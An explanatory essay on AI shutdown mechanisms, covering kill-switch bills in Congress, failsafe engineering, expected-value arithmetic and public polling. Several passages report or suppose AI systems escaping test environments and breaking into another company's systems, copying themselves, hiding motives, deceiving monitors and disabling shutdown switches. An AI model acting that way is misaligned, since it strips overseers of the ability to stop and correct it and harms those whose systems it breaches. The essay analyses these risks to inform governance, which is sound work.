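# Whether a shutdown mechanism makes advanced AI development politically and ethically acceptable

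## What a shutdown mechanism is and what it is said to settle

A shutdown mechanism is any technical and organisational means of stopping a running artificial intelligence (AI) system, from blocking users' access to cutting off its electricity. Legislators and journalists usually call it a kill switch. The idea has gained prominence as developers have given AI models tools to run code, move money or log in to other computers. A model with such tools can do damage without a person carrying out each step, and people want to know that someone can stop it.

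Some supporters of a shutdown switch argue that it is acceptable to build a powerful AI system if people can turn it off. Nathaniel Moran, a Republican congressman who co-sponsors a US bill to require such switches, wants AI development to continue provided that humans keep the ability to control what they build, Anadolu Agency reported in July 2026. This argument depends on what "off" means, which is less clear for an AI system than for the lifts and trains that most people already ride knowing somebody can stop them.

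### What "off" can mean

An advanced AI model is a very large file of numbers, called parameters or weights. The file does nothing until computers load it and calculate with it to answer a request, a process engineers call inference. Running frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, takes racks of specialised chips, so developers usually keep the weights in their own or a cloud company's data centres and let customers reach the model through a website or programming interface. Someone can intervene at many points between the customer and the chips, and an intervention at one point may not affect the others.

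*Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) sorts the possible interventions into five groups: restricting particular users, limiting how often anyone can use the model, restricting its capabilities, restricting what people may use it for, and shutting it down. Shutdown has four versions. A developer can withdraw the model from the market, cut power to the part of the data centre that hosts it, destroy the model and its data, or keep it off the market until an independent review approves its return. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a U.S. House of Representatives bill that Moran co-sponsors, draws on much the same measures.

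| Kind of stop | What changes | Who can do it |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping inference | The chips stop producing outputs; the weights stay in storage | The developer, or the company that runs the computers |
| Ending access | Some or all customers lose the model; the developer can still run it internally | The developer; a business that has built a product on the model, for its own users |
| Slowing it down | The model answers fewer requests or gets less computing power | The developer or the cloud company |
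| Disabling a capability | The model loses web browsing, for instance, or a filter blocks dangerous outputs | The developer; whoever holds the accounts that the model's tools need |
| Returning to an earlier version | Customers' products fall back on an older model | The developer; businesses that kept a fallback ready |
| Cutting power | Part of the data centre goes dark | The data-centre operator |

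Which of these makes sense depends on the danger. O'Brien and his co-authors describe two hypothetical cases. In the first, political agitators use a company's model to run a destabilisation campaign against a small country's government, and the company lowers the number of prompts customers can send per hour, exempting emergency services and similar users. In the second, attackers get round a model's safety filters faster than its developer can patch them. The developer considers keeping a few trusted customers connected, but realises that the attackers could break into those accounts too, and withdraws the model for everyone. Companies have also withdrawn real systems. Microsoft pulled its chatbot Tay within 16 hours because of its toxic output, and Meta pulled its model Galactica, which made things up, within three days.

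A shutdown cannot always be limited to the users it is meant for. In June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreigners from two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had no way to sort its users by nationality, so it cut off everyone.

The table's last column does not show a difficulty that grows once models act as agents, carrying out long tasks with little supervision. Perez (2026) points out in *The Law of Stop*, a legal study of how societies halt dangerous machinery, that the developer, the business deploying the agent and the operator of the infrastructure can each stop part of such a system, but none can stop all of it. This is because the model only requests actions, which separate software carries out. To send an email, for example, the model emits a request, and an ordinary program holding the password to the mail account sends the message. Whoever controls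 that program can revoke the password or cut the connection, whatever the model produces. Equally, the developer may halt the model while tasks it has already scheduled keep running on someone else's machines.

An incident in July 2026 shows that some shutdown mechanisms might do little. Agents that OpenAI was testing internally escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Ending customer access would not have affected the agents, because they were not serving customers. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion on its own systems without knowing whose agents were responsible, and OpenAI traced the attack to itself four days later.

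The ability to stop a system is also different from the legal or institutional power to order a halt, which Perez calls interruption authority. Different parties often hold the ability and the authority. Under the bill in Congress, for example, officials would have no direct means of stopping a system; they would issue an order and the company would carry it out.

All of this assumes that the developer still controls the computers running the model. The developer of an open-weight model does not, because it publishes the parameters for download and anyone with suitable hardware can run a private copy. The developer has no account to suspend and no central service to slow down. Releasing an older version would not replace the copies on other people's machines, and cutting power would require finding every machine first. O'Brien and colleagues exclude open models from their scheme because,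 they say, its restrictions are largely unenforceable there. The congressional bill applies only to companies that offer a model through an interface or hosted service. A developer also loses control of a closed model if someone steals its weights and posts them online.

### Failsafe in the strict sense

People often describe a kill switch as a failsafe, meaning a safeguard of last resort. Engineers use the word more narrowly, for a design in which a fault leaves the system in a safe state. *Fail-safe Systems*, an overview from the engineering association IEEE, traces the idea to railway signalling in the late nineteenth century. If a wire broke or a relay failed, the signal showed "stop". Designers make the unpowered condition the safe one, so a loss of power triggers the protective response without anyone having to decide on it.

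American railway law still works this way. The Code of Federal Regulations, in *49 CFR part 236 subpart I PTC Systems*, defines a safe state as one in which a system cannot cause death or injury when it fails. Another of its rules, on passenger trains, covers failure of the shutdown control itself. If a hardware or software fault could prevent the crew from shutting down the engine electronically, the train must either cut its own power and fuel or give the crew a non-electronic way to do so.

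Most proposed AI kill switches lack this property. Someone has to notice the danger, decide to act and send a command, and the equipment has to receive it and carry it out. If any of these steps fails, the model keeps running. The emergency stop button beside an escalator is similar, because it works only if somebody presses it. Perez recounts an accident at a station near Boston in February 2026, in which an escalator caught a man's clothing and tightened it around his throat. Riders walked past for more than twenty minutes without anyone pressing the marked button, and he died ten days later.

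Automatic triggers would reduce the delay from human decision-making, and O'Brien and his co-authors recommend considering them where a failure unfolds quickly. They still fall short of the strict standard, because a monitor won't trigger a shutdown if it breaks silently or the AI system deceives it. A failsafe design would have to reverse the default, so that the model ran only while it kept receiving fresh permission and stopped whenever that permission lapsed, whether because an official had withdrawn it or a cable had failed.

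Even then, shutting the system down would have to be safe, and it may not be. A signal stuck at "stop" mostly causes delay. But Perez explains that halting a chemical plant abruptly can release heat and pressure that the running process holds in check, so operators shut it down in a fixed order. An AI system that helps run a hospital or a power grid may be more like the plant than the signal. A safety system that runs on software can also be attacked. In 2017, investigators at a Saudi petrochemical plant found malware built to reprogram the plant's safety controllers. They found it only because it had accidentally shut the plant down.

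### One system, or AI development as a whole

The phrase "off switch" has a second use in AI policy, and confusing it with the first causes real problems. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) uses it to mean the technical, legal and institutional machinery for stopping dangerous AI development everywhere. Barnett and Scher wrote the paper for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that regards advanced AI as likely to end in human extinction on the present course. Using this switch would begin what they call a "Halt", a worldwide moratorium on developing and deploying frontier systems until the field had good reason to be confident that it could resume without catastrophic risk. They think that might take decades.

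To stop one system, a company needs control over its own servers, but stopping AI development would require governments to know where the specialised chips are, restrict their use, and agree on enforcement. A company with a perfect shutdown switch for its current model could still be free to train a more dangerous one. Conversely, a moratorium on new training could leave every existing model running, though the one Barnett and Scher propose also covers deployment.

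The two switches also tend to serve opposite arguments. For Moran, control over individual systems allows development to continue. Barnett and Scher want the larger switch because they expect that the world will need to stop development. They consider it uncontroversial that humanity should at least be able to stop, and someone who doubts their forecast of extinction could still agree. But support for one switch is little evidence of support for the other. From here on, "shutdown mechanism" means a way of stopping a system in operation.

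### Accepted and acceptable

A technology is politically acceptable when the public and its institutions in fact consent to it. It is ethically acceptable when imposing its risks on people is justified, regardless of what they tolerate. Opinion polls, votes and court rulings are evidence of political acceptability, but they cannot settle whether the risks are justified, which depends on who bears them, who benefits, and whether those exposed had any say.

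COMPAS, a program that estimates how likely a defendant is to reoffend, shows how a system can be politically acceptable without being ethically acceptable. American courts used its scores for years in bail and sentencing decisions. Journalists documented a racial skew in the scores in 2016, and defendants challenged them in court. That same year, the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to keep using the program at sentencing, subject to some cautions. In Perez's account, neither the courts that heard challenges nor anyone else halted it. The program therefore had institutional consent, a fairly solid form of political acceptability. People can dispute how unfair the scores were and by what measure, but the courts' continued use of them does not justify making a defendant bear the risk of a skewed score.

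A safeguard can widen this gap. Perez cites Ben Green's study of forty-one policies that require a human to oversee government algorithms. Green concluded that the policies legitimize the algorithms by relying on a check that humans cannot perform. People could likewise consent to a system because it has a shutdown mechanism that would not stop it in practice. A mechanism that works well could also fail to persuade anyone to accept the system.

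### The argument in premises

Laid out in full, the argument from a shutdown mechanism to the acceptability of building powerful AI runs roughly as follows.

1. People can stop the system. The means exist, and they reach every copy that matters.
2. The system will not defeat the stop. Either it has corrigibility, a disposition to accept correction and shutdown by its operators, or the controls hold without its cooperation. The worry here is misalignment, a system's pursuit of goals that its developers or users did not intend.
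3. Someone will notice the danger and act in time, before a loss of control, in which the system acts outside human direction and people cannot readily correct or stop it.
4. Stopping is affordable, so that those in charge will not keep a dangerous system running because too much depends on it.
5. The power to stop is in legitimate hands, and holding it does not itself produce a dangerous concentration of power, the gathering of decisive economic, political or military control in a few hands.
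6. Having the switch does not increase risk-taking. Safety researchers call the opposite effect risk compensation: people take more risk because a safeguard is in place.
7. Therefore developing the system is acceptable.

The argument needs all six premises to be true. Suppose each had a 90 per cent chance of being true and they were independent. The chance that all six held would be 0.9 to the sixth power, or about 53 per cent. But the premises are not independent. For example, a system good at hiding from its monitors would probably be good at evading shutdown too. When premises tend to be true or false together, the joint chance is higher than simple multiplication gives, though it can never exceed the chance of the least likely premise. Meeting some premises can also make others harder to meet. Stopping a system in time may require one official or executive to act within minutes and without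 much review, and premise 5 gives people reason to worry about that sort of power.

The following sections cover who makes this argument, how the public and lawmakers have received it, and whether its premises hold. The seventh line follows from the sixth only if we assume that people may impose a serious risk on others as long as somebody can end it. Stopping a system does not undo the harm it has already done, and the people harmed may never have agreed to the risk.

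## The argument that being able to stop a system makes it acceptable to build

Regulators often let companies sell products without proof of long-term safety, partly because they can withdraw any that turn out to be dangerous. Supporters of AI shutdown requirements reason similarly about frontier models. No test before release can show that a model will never do serious damage, but if people can stop the model, the damage from a mistaken release is limited to what it does before they stop it. Microsoft's short-lived release of Tay was a mistake of this kind. A regulator who accepts this reasoning can allow a release without being certain that the model is safe, as long as the regulator knows that the developer can stop it and that the harm done in the meantime will be tolerable.

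### What supporters say

Ted Lieu, the California Democrat who introduced the AI Kill Switch Act with Moran, presents it as a light requirement. "We don't slow down how they build their models," he told CNBC in August 2026, in an interview the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu republished as *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (2026). Companies would build their models as they do now, and if a catastrophic flaw came to light, the company or the government could shut the model down. Lieu compared this to crash testing, but a product recall seems a closer match, because carmakers run crash tests before they sell a car and recall it if someone finds a fault afterwards.

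Moran calls human control of AI a matter of "stewardship" in the bill's announcement, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, a Washington nonprofit, says in the same announcement that no law requires the companies building the most powerful models to be able to shut them down. He wants Congress to act before a crisis, so that "humans remain the ones who can say stop". Mark Beall, president of the AI Policy Network, another advocacy group, goes further. "Brakes are the reason cars go fast," he says, predicting that developers with good controls would release products sooner and win customers in higher-stakes markets.

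Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, has his own bill, the AI Emergency Button Act, which would require AI kill switches but let companies decide when to use them. According to the Turkish news site Anews, he fears that a model could improve itself until nobody can control it, and he wants "a balance between innovation and public safety". In The New York Sun's *Rand Paul Spikes Kennedy’s Bill To Mandate AI ‘Kill Switches’*, he calls a kill switch "basically an emergency shut-off" and his bill imperfect but necessary.

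Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, blocked Kennedy's attempt to fast-track the bill in September 2026. Paul thought Congress should understand the technology before imposing broad requirements, and proposed a committee to study it. Kennedy replied that another study could mean more delay. The shutdown argument supports Kennedy here, since a switch is most useful to people who don't yet understand the technology. But it supports him only if requiring a switch adds little burden, and Paul doubted that too. He asked whether doctors would have to build one into software that analyses prescriptions.

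### Less than a ban or a licence

A shutdown requirement looks modest beside the alternatives in Congress. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* describes a House bill that would forbid developers from training, modifying or fine-tuning advanced systems until a new federal department had hired its staff and written safety rules. The bill would also ban superintelligence, which it defines partly as AI that surpasses human cognitive abilities across most fields. People who recklessly broke some of its provisions could go to prison for up to 20 years.

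Licensing would be milder, but the developer would still have to satisfy someone before release. A 2025 bill from Senator Josh Hawley came close to this: it would have fined developers $1 million a day for deploying a system without first complying with a federal programme. Reason (2025) reported that Dean Ball of the Foundation for American Innovation called the bill "a federally mandated veto point on the future of AI". An executive order from the Trump administration has since ruled out mandatory licensing of new models. A developer with a working switch could train and release a model without asking anyone, and the government would intervene only if something went wrong.

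Some people dispute that the burden is small. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Reason in *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026) that the government was "very unlikely" to be able to use such a law promptly against a cyber intrusion. He thought officials were far more likely to misuse it or create unforeseen problems. If he is right, the law would bring very little benefit even if its burden were small.

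The demand is modest, which helps explain who supports it. Connor Leahy of ControlAI, a group that campaigns against superintelligent AI, called the Lieu–Moran bill "a great step in the right direction" and said more work was needed to address the risk of human extinction. Lieu insists the bill would not slow developers down, yet his office reposted an opinion article that supports it partly for that purpose. *AI models are escaping their cages. It's time for a kill switch* (2026) argues for this and other bills on the ground that AI companies need to slow their race.

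Supporters tend to call shutdown requirements common sense, a description that doesn't require them to agree on how dangerous AI is. Lieu used the phrase in November 2026 (Broadband Breakfast, *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill*, 2026), as did Steinhauser (Giella, *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress*, 2026). Leahy had used it in July. Shutdown requirements have support in both parties, but the law firm Crowell & Moring sees bipartisan support emerging for superintelligence bans as well (*Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, 2026).

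### Reversibility and option value

Economists explained why the ability to reverse a decision is valuable decades before anyone proposed a kill switch for AI. In 1964 Burton Weisbrod argued that it might be a mistake to close a park even if entrance fees could not cover its costs, because people who had not yet visited would pay something to keep the chance of visiting. That willingness to pay became known as option value, a term now often used more broadly for the value of being able to decide later.

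Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher gave the broader idea a mathematical form in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974). They imagined planners deciding whether to develop a wild area now or wait until they knew more about its value. Irreversible development would prevent the planners from acting on what they learned later. Arrow and Fisher showed that planners should count this loss against developing now, even if they are not averse to risk. Claude Henry reached a similar result the same year. He found that planners who replace uncertain outcomes with their averages will choose irreversible projects too often.

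Suppose a dam is equally likely to bring a net gain of 10 or a net loss of 8, and the planners will find out which within a year. If they build now and cannot remove the dam, they gain 1 on average. If they can wait at no cost, they will build only in the good case, and gain 5 on average. If they could instead build now and remove the dam if the news was bad, for a total loss of 1, they would gain 4.5 on average, and waiting would be only slightly better.

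The shutdown argument treats building an AI system as a reversible decision. Running the system teaches people things that testing could not, and the switch lets them act on what they learn. Alexander Robichek and James Van Horne argued similarly in 1967 that a project is worth more to a firm if the firm can abandon it midway.

The dam example works only because the planners learn the truth before most of the loss occurs. If the dam burst in its first week, being able to remove it after a year would not help. Similarly, a shutdown mechanism would not help if an AI system did most of its harm before anyone noticed a problem, or behaved well until no one could shut it down.

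Whether people can reverse a decision to release a model also depends on how it is released. Withdrawing a hosted model is like removing the dam, but publishing a model's weights is much closer to building a dam that nobody can remove. Lieu, whose bill excludes open-weight models, called them "a difficult problem" on CNBC. Arrow and Fisher's reasoning applies fully to releasing weights, and it favours waiting.

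### A worked example

A simple calculation shows how much the argument depends on the switch working. All the numbers are invented, and only their relative sizes matter. Suppose an AI system would bring a benefit B of 10. It has a chance p of 0.05 of failing dangerously. If nobody stops it, the loss L is 1,000. If somebody does, the loss r is 20, because the system does some damage first. The chance that the stop works, given a dangerous failure, is s. The expected value of building the system is then

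Value = B − p[(1 − s)L + s·r].

With no stop, s is zero and the value is 10 − 0.05 × 1,000, or −40, so nobody who accepts these numbers should build the system. If the stop works nine times in ten, the expected loss from a dangerous failure falls from 1,000 to 118, and the value rises to +4.1. Building the system is then a reasonable bet, even though it is as likely to fail as before. The value reaches zero when s is about 0.82.

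A switch that works 90 per cent of the time therefore passes by some margin. But the stop works only if somebody notices the failure, somebody orders a stop in time, and the order takes effect. Suppose each step has a 90 per cent chance of success, given that the earlier ones succeeded. The chance that all three succeed is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 0.73, and the value of building the system falls to −4.3.

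| Case | Chance the stop works (s) | Value of building |
|---|---|---|
| No stop | 0 | −40 |
| Three steps at 90 per cent each | 0.729 | −4.3 |
| Two steps at 90 per cent, one perfect | 0.81 | −0.3 |
| Break-even | about 0.816 | 0 |
| Stop works nine times in ten overall | 0.9 | +4.1 |
| Stop always works | 1 | +9 |

The third row is relevant to the bills in Congress, which would mainly require developers to be able to stop a system. Even if a law made that step work every time, the value would be just below zero if the other two steps each succeeded 90 per cent of the time. If all three steps were equally reliable, each would have to succeed about 93.5 per cent of the time to break even.

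People who work on security tend to worry about the steps before shutdown. "Detection is the real bottleneck," TJ Marlin told Computer Weekly in *US government to consider AI Kill Switch law*, adding that nobody had defined who decides or how fast. Marlin runs an AI security software company, Guardrail Technologies, so he has a commercial interest in saying this, but the arithmetic supports his claim. He also thinks a switch has to reach everything an agent can touch, since killing an agent that has already broken into a network leaves its foothold there. Giella reports that Bill Gates, Microsoft's co-founder, wants policymakers to require monitoring instead of a shutdown mechanism. Gates thinks today's systems can't yet seize computers and escape shutdown. If he is right, shutdown is already fairly reliable, and better monitoring would do more good than a better switch.

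The same formula helps to explain why people who disagree about AI can all support a switch. Without one, building the system is worthwhile only for someone who puts the chance of dangerous failure below 1 per cent. A switch that works nine times in ten raises that limit to about 8.5 per cent, so many people who would have objected can agree to build. Someone who puts the chance at 20 per cent will still object, because the value of building is −13.6. But that person has more reason to want the switch than the people it persuades, because without it the value would be −190.

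Support for a shutdown requirement is weak evidence that people think being able to stop a system makes it acceptable to build. Moran and Leahy both want a shutdown switch, but Moran wants it alongside an AI industry that keeps advancing, while Leahy wants it as protection against systems that he may well think nobody should build.

### What the calculation assumes

The argument's most obvious assumption is that the worst loss is finite. If L were 10,000 instead of 1,000, the break-even point for s would rise from about 0.82 to 0.98. If L were a million, the stop would have to work about 9,998 times in 10,000. Someone who thinks that an unstopped failure could kill everyone, and that no finite number captures such a loss, will accept only a perfect switch. The argument is therefore strongest for serious but limited disasters, such as a large cyberattack, and weakest for the catastrophe that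 most worries groups like Leahy's.

The calculation also adds everything up in one unit. It counts a developer's profits towards B and a stranger's injuries towards L, as though the profits could make up for the injuries. It does not settle whether that is fair to the stranger.

The formula also leaves out the harm the switch itself could cause. Marlin asks what happens "when a false alarm takes down something critical", and warns that criminals could steal the switch, hold it for ransom or fake an order. In the favourable case, an average loss of 4.1 from false alarms and sabotage would be enough to cancel the gain. More sensitive monitors would catch more real failures, but they would probably produce more false alarms too.

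The formula also omits the option of waiting. It sets the value of not building at zero, as if the only choice were to build now or never. Arrow and Fisher would ask about delay. Suppose waiting a year cut the benefit from 10 to 9 but gave researchers time to halve the chance of dangerous failure. With the same 90 per cent switch, the value would be about +6.1, compared with +4.1 from building at once. A good switch weakens the case for waiting but doesn't eliminate it. The strength of that case depends on how much people would learn in the meantime and whether competitors would also wait.

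The assumption most likely to mislead people is that s is the same for every dangerous failure. Suppose a developer tests its switch and finds that it works 99 times in 100. With s at 0.99, the formula gives a value of +8.5. But if the system has disabled the switch or copied itself elsewhere in one dangerous failure out of five, and the stop never works in those cases, s across all dangerous failures is about 0.79 and the value is −1.2. The developer's tests could have been honest and still missed this, because they measured how the switch handles ordinary faults and not the failures that matter most, in which the system has evaded the switch.

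Semafor notes that AI models have already tried to copy themselves, hide their motives and disable shutdown switches. Lieu wants to require kill switches partly because AI systems might "resist human intervention." That possibility is a good reason to want a switch, but it also suggests that the switch would be least reliable in the cases that worry him most.

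## Whether a shutdown mechanism reassures the public

Between 13 and 15 September 2026, the research firm Public First questioned 2,064 US adults online for the news organisation Politico. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) reported that 17 per cent thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20 per cent saw a significant risk and 26 per cent a moderate one. These add up to 63 per cent, the total in Politico's summary, as quoted in Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity*. Asked about the development of more advanced models, 48 per cent would pause it, 31 per cent would continue it, and 22 per cent did not know.

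In *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, Klaassen and Frazier (2026) cite these results before turning to lawmakers' proposals for kill switches. But neither of Politico's questions was about a switch, so the results don't show that a frightened public wants one or that having one would calm it. Other polls show that people want developers to have a switch, but they provide very little evidence about whether having one would make people accept powerful AI.

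### Support for requiring a switch

The AI Policy Institute, a US research and polling group, surveyed 1,007 likely voters on 10 and 11 June 2026 (*AI Toplines*, 2026). Eighty-six per cent agreed that there should be "a guaranteed 'off switch' for the most powerful AI systems", 6 per cent disagreed and 9 per cent were unsure. Support was similar among Democrats (88 per cent) and Republicans (83 per cent), but lower among voters under 35 (74 per cent).

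In the Future of Life Institute's poll *AI Principles* (2026), 69 per cent of likely voters strongly agreed that powerful AI systems must have mechanisms that let human operators "promptly shut them down". Another 14 per cent somewhat agreed, and 3 per cent disagreed. The poll surveyed 1,004 likely voters on 19 and 20 February 2026. The institute is a nonprofit that campaigns for tighter limits on AI.

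Support this broad is unlikely to be a sampling accident, but the 86 per cent figure probably overstates how firm it is. The AI Policy Institute presented the off-switch statement without a counterargument. When it asked about single policies and gave arguments for and against, support ranged from 55 to 71 per cent, though those were different policies, so the comparison is loose. The question order may also have raised support, because voters had just considered two statements about losing control of AI.

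The word "guaranteed" also matters, because a voter who wants a guaranteed switch might think much less of one that works nine times in ten. *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), the institute's report on the poll, acknowledges that the question specified no mechanism. The question also didn't mention cost, false alarms or who would operate the switch.

Still, support stays high when people hear an objection. The Future of Life Institute also asked its respondents to choose between two short statements, one in favour of human control, honesty from developers and "a dependable off-switch", and the other against hard control rules because they slow progress and block useful systems. Respondents preferred the first by 77 per cent to 11, though some may have chosen it for the part about honesty.

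A switch is also about as popular as many other safeguards. The Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, found 86 per cent support for independent safety standards for AI companies. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026), about 8 in 10 US adults told the Associated Press and its polling partner NORC that it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many wanted the government to protect workers. It seems likely that most respondents are expressing a general wish for someone to be in charge of AI, and that a question about an off switch is one way to detect that wish.

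Focus groups gave similar results. In July and August 2026, the research firm Engagious played messages about AI risk to conservative and liberal men and women, who turned a dial to register their reactions. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) gives no percentages, but reports that in the first round, participants supported six proposed measures, including a company kill switch, whether or not they worried about future catastrophes.

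The second round suggests that campaigning for a kill switch could make people more afraid, even if they all end up supporting it, because campaigners have to explain why AI needs one. Engagious had found that warnings from AI executives did not convince conservatives, so it replaced the warnings with the story of the July break-in at Hugging Face. Most participants had not heard of the break-in, and many were horrified. Catastrophic risks that had sounded like speculation now seemed plausible.

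There is less evidence from outside the United States. The campaign group ControlAI and the pollster YouGov surveyed 2,344 British adults on 16 and 17 January 2025. ControlAI's *2025 Poll Results* (2025) lists 75 per cent support for prohibiting AI that could break out of its environment and 87 per cent for a safety regime for AI development, but no result on a switch. After AI systems broke out of tests in 2026, YouGov asked Britons what should follow. Sixty-four per cent supported making companies legally liable for the damage, 61 per cent wanted stricter government rules on testing, and 24 per cent supported self-regulation. Politico also put its question about a pause to people in Canada, Britain, France, Spain and Germany. Support ranged from 45 per cent in Germany to 51 per cent in Britain, as the Romanian broadcaster Digi24 reported in *Panica legată de Inteligența Artificială se răspândește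 la nivel global*. Britons and Germans may well want a switch as much as Americans do, but these polls don't establish that.

### Whether people would accept AI because it has a switch

None of these polls measures whether a switch makes development acceptable, and no other published survey seems to either. But the two main switch polls show that many people who want a switch also want to hold development back.

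In the Future of Life Institute's February poll, 69 per cent agreed that superintelligence should stay prohibited until scientists broadly agree it can be built safely and the public strongly supports it. Since 83 per cent wanted shutdown mechanisms, at least 52 per cent must have supported both. In the AI Policy Institute's poll, 82 per cent agreed that companies should not build systems smarter than humans until they can demonstrate control, so at least 68 per cent must have supported both that condition and an off switch.

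A supporter of the shutdown argument could reply that a working switch would be the demonstration of control these voters are asking for, and for some of them it might be. But people can agree that companies shouldn't build something until they can control it without agreeing to let them build it afterwards, and voters might have other objections. Fox News' *Move over Big Brother, voters see Big Tech as greater threat* (2026) describes a fight over data centres that a switch would not settle. Most adults in the AP-NORC poll considered protecting workers an important task for the government, and a switch would not do that either.

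A survey by the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) found that 49.5 per cent of Americans disagreed that creating AI would be wrong regardless of its benefits, while only 35.6 per cent agreed that it would be irresponsible not to create it. Many people evidently neither reject AI outright nor feel obliged to build it, and a safeguard might win them over.

In a September 2026 Data for Progress poll of more than 1,300 likely voters, 68 per cent supported a bill to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence (Common Dreams, *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause*). The previous autumn, the Future of Life Institute (2025) reported that just under two-thirds of US adults supported an immediate pause until developers had proved their systems safe. The best evidence that safeguards can still win people over comes from the AI Policy Institute, which offered voters a temporary ban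 twice, with a different alternative each time.

| Poll | Choice offered | Share for pausing or banning |
|---|---|---|
| Common Dreams, on the Data for Progress poll | Support or oppose the bill | 68% |
| Future of Life Institute, 2025 | Support or oppose a pause until safety is proven | Just under two-thirds |
| AI Policy Institute | Temporary ban, or no regulation | 63% |
| The Blaze, on the Politico poll | Pause, or continue | 48% |
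| AI Policy Institute | Temporary ban, or mandatory guardrails | 21% |

Support for the ban fell by 42 points when the alternative was guardrails rather than no regulation. The guardrails included measures to prevent AI from evading human control, so a shutdown mechanism would qualify. But they also included security standards and protection against bioweapons, and there is no way to tell which of these persuaded voters. In a similar pair of questions about local data centres, support for keeping them out fell by less, from 57 to 38 per cent, when the alternative included guardrails. Those guardrails covered job protections such as retraining.

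These results fit the shutdown argument reasonably well. Many people who say they would stop AI development seem to mean that they would rather stop it than leave it unregulated. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) also reports that Americans want to slow development but not stop it. But a voter who prefers guardrails to a ban could still think both options are bad, and the institute didn't ask whether development with guardrails would be acceptable.

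In a better study, pollsters would describe the same AI system to everyone, tell a random half that its developer can shut it down, and ask everyone whether the developer should go ahead. Any difference in the answers beyond chance would be due to hearing about the shutdown mechanism. Other groups could be told that the mechanism works 90 per cent of the time, or that the government controls it.

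### Experiments on control

Psychologists have run experiments of this kind on much smaller systems. Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey, in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), paid people to predict students' scores on a maths test. Participants could use their own predictions or those of a statistical model they knew to be imperfect. About a third chose the model when they could not change its predictions, compared with about three-quarters when they could adjust them by up to 10 percentile points.

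People wanted some say over the outcome, but how much they had hardly mattered. In a second experiment, the researchers let some people make adjustments of up to 5 points and others up to 2. About seven in ten people in each group chose the model, compared with just under half of those who could make no changes.

Lingwei Cheng and Alexandra Chouldechova repeated the test in 2023 with participants from two online platforms and mostly confirmed the effect. They also let some people influence how the model was made. Choosing the training algorithm made people more willing to use the model, but choosing its inputs did not. Combining control over how the model was made with control over its predictions worked no better than either alone.

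Experiments that David Glass and Jerome Singer began in the late 1960s come closer to the case of a shutdown mechanism than adjusting a prediction does. They exposed people to bursts of loud, unpredictable noise while they worked. They gave some of them a button, said it would end the noise, and asked them not to use it unless they had to. Although everyone heard the same noise, people who had the button and left it alone later persisted longer at insoluble puzzles and made fewer proofreading mistakes than people who had no button. Believing that they could stop the noise seems to have made it less of a strain.

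A shutdown switch might reassure people for years without anyone using it, which is encouraging for the shutdown argument. It is also worrying, because a switch that didn't work might reassure them too. The unused button in Glass and Singer's experiment would have had the same effect if they had never connected it.

In *The Illusion of Control* (2018), Kristen Vaccaro and colleagues gave people settings for a social media feed, some of which worked and some of which acted at random. People were more satisfied with the feed when it had settings, whether or not the settings worked. They could not easily tell the difference, because a feed has no obviously correct order. The public is in much the same position with an AI shutdown mechanism, since almost nobody outside the company that built it can test it.

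Apparent control may reassure people as much as real control until something goes wrong. Their reaction after that is harder to predict. In experiments published in 2015, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey found that people lost confidence in a forecasting model after seeing it make mistakes, even when it outperformed them. A shutdown switch that failed in public might damage confidence in a similar way, perhaps more so if the developer had advertised it as a guarantee.

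People can insist on having controls in a technology they would still rather not use. In a 2016 survey of American drivers by Brandon Schoettle and Michael Sivak, around 95 per cent wanted a completely self-driving car to have a steering wheel and pedals or some other controls. Yet fewer than one in six preferred a completely self-driving car to one they drove at least partly themselves.

All of these studies also gave or offered control to the participants, whereas an AI shutdown mechanism would usually belong to a company or a government. In June 2026, 79 per cent of Americans told Fox News that they controlled the technology they used, and 20 per cent said it controlled them. In the same month, 56 per cent of voters surveyed by the AI Policy Institute were more concerned than excited about AI. Feeling in control of their own technology apparently does little to ease people's worries about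 what an AI company might build. One liberal woman in the Engagious groups, hearing about proposed safeguards, asked who was "regulating the regulators".

### Railway brakes and sterile seeds

Railways are the more favorable precedent for requiring a stopping mechanism by law. A continuous brake acts on carriages along the whole train, so the driver can stop it without crew members turning a handbrake on each vehicle. In June 1889, a crowded excursion train stalled on a slope near Armagh in Ireland. The crew uncoupled the rear carriages, which disabled their continuous brake, and the carriages rolled back into another train. About 80 people died, many of them children. Within three months, Parliament had empowered the Board of Trade, the government department that oversaw railways, to order continuous brakes on passenger trains. These brakes had to engage automatically if the connection failed.

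The United States followed four years later. As Perez notes, Congress required interstate railroads to fit continuous brakes so that the engineer of a train "can control its speed". The deaths of railway workers, who had been climbing along moving freight trains to set the brakes by hand, did much to bring about the law.

British passengers were already making hundreds of millions of railway journeys a year before Armagh, so compulsory brakes were not what persuaded the public to accept railways. People had kept travelling while the Board of Trade spent more than a decade pressing companies to improve their brakes. The disaster made Parliament willing to require the safeguard. If AI follows the same pattern, a serious accident might lead to a shutdown law that does little to change how many people use AI.

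Passengers felt train brakes work at every station, so their trust rested on constant public testing. An AI developer, however, might go years without shutting down a frontier model in an emergency. Regular shutdown drills in front of independent observers would give the public some of the same evidence.

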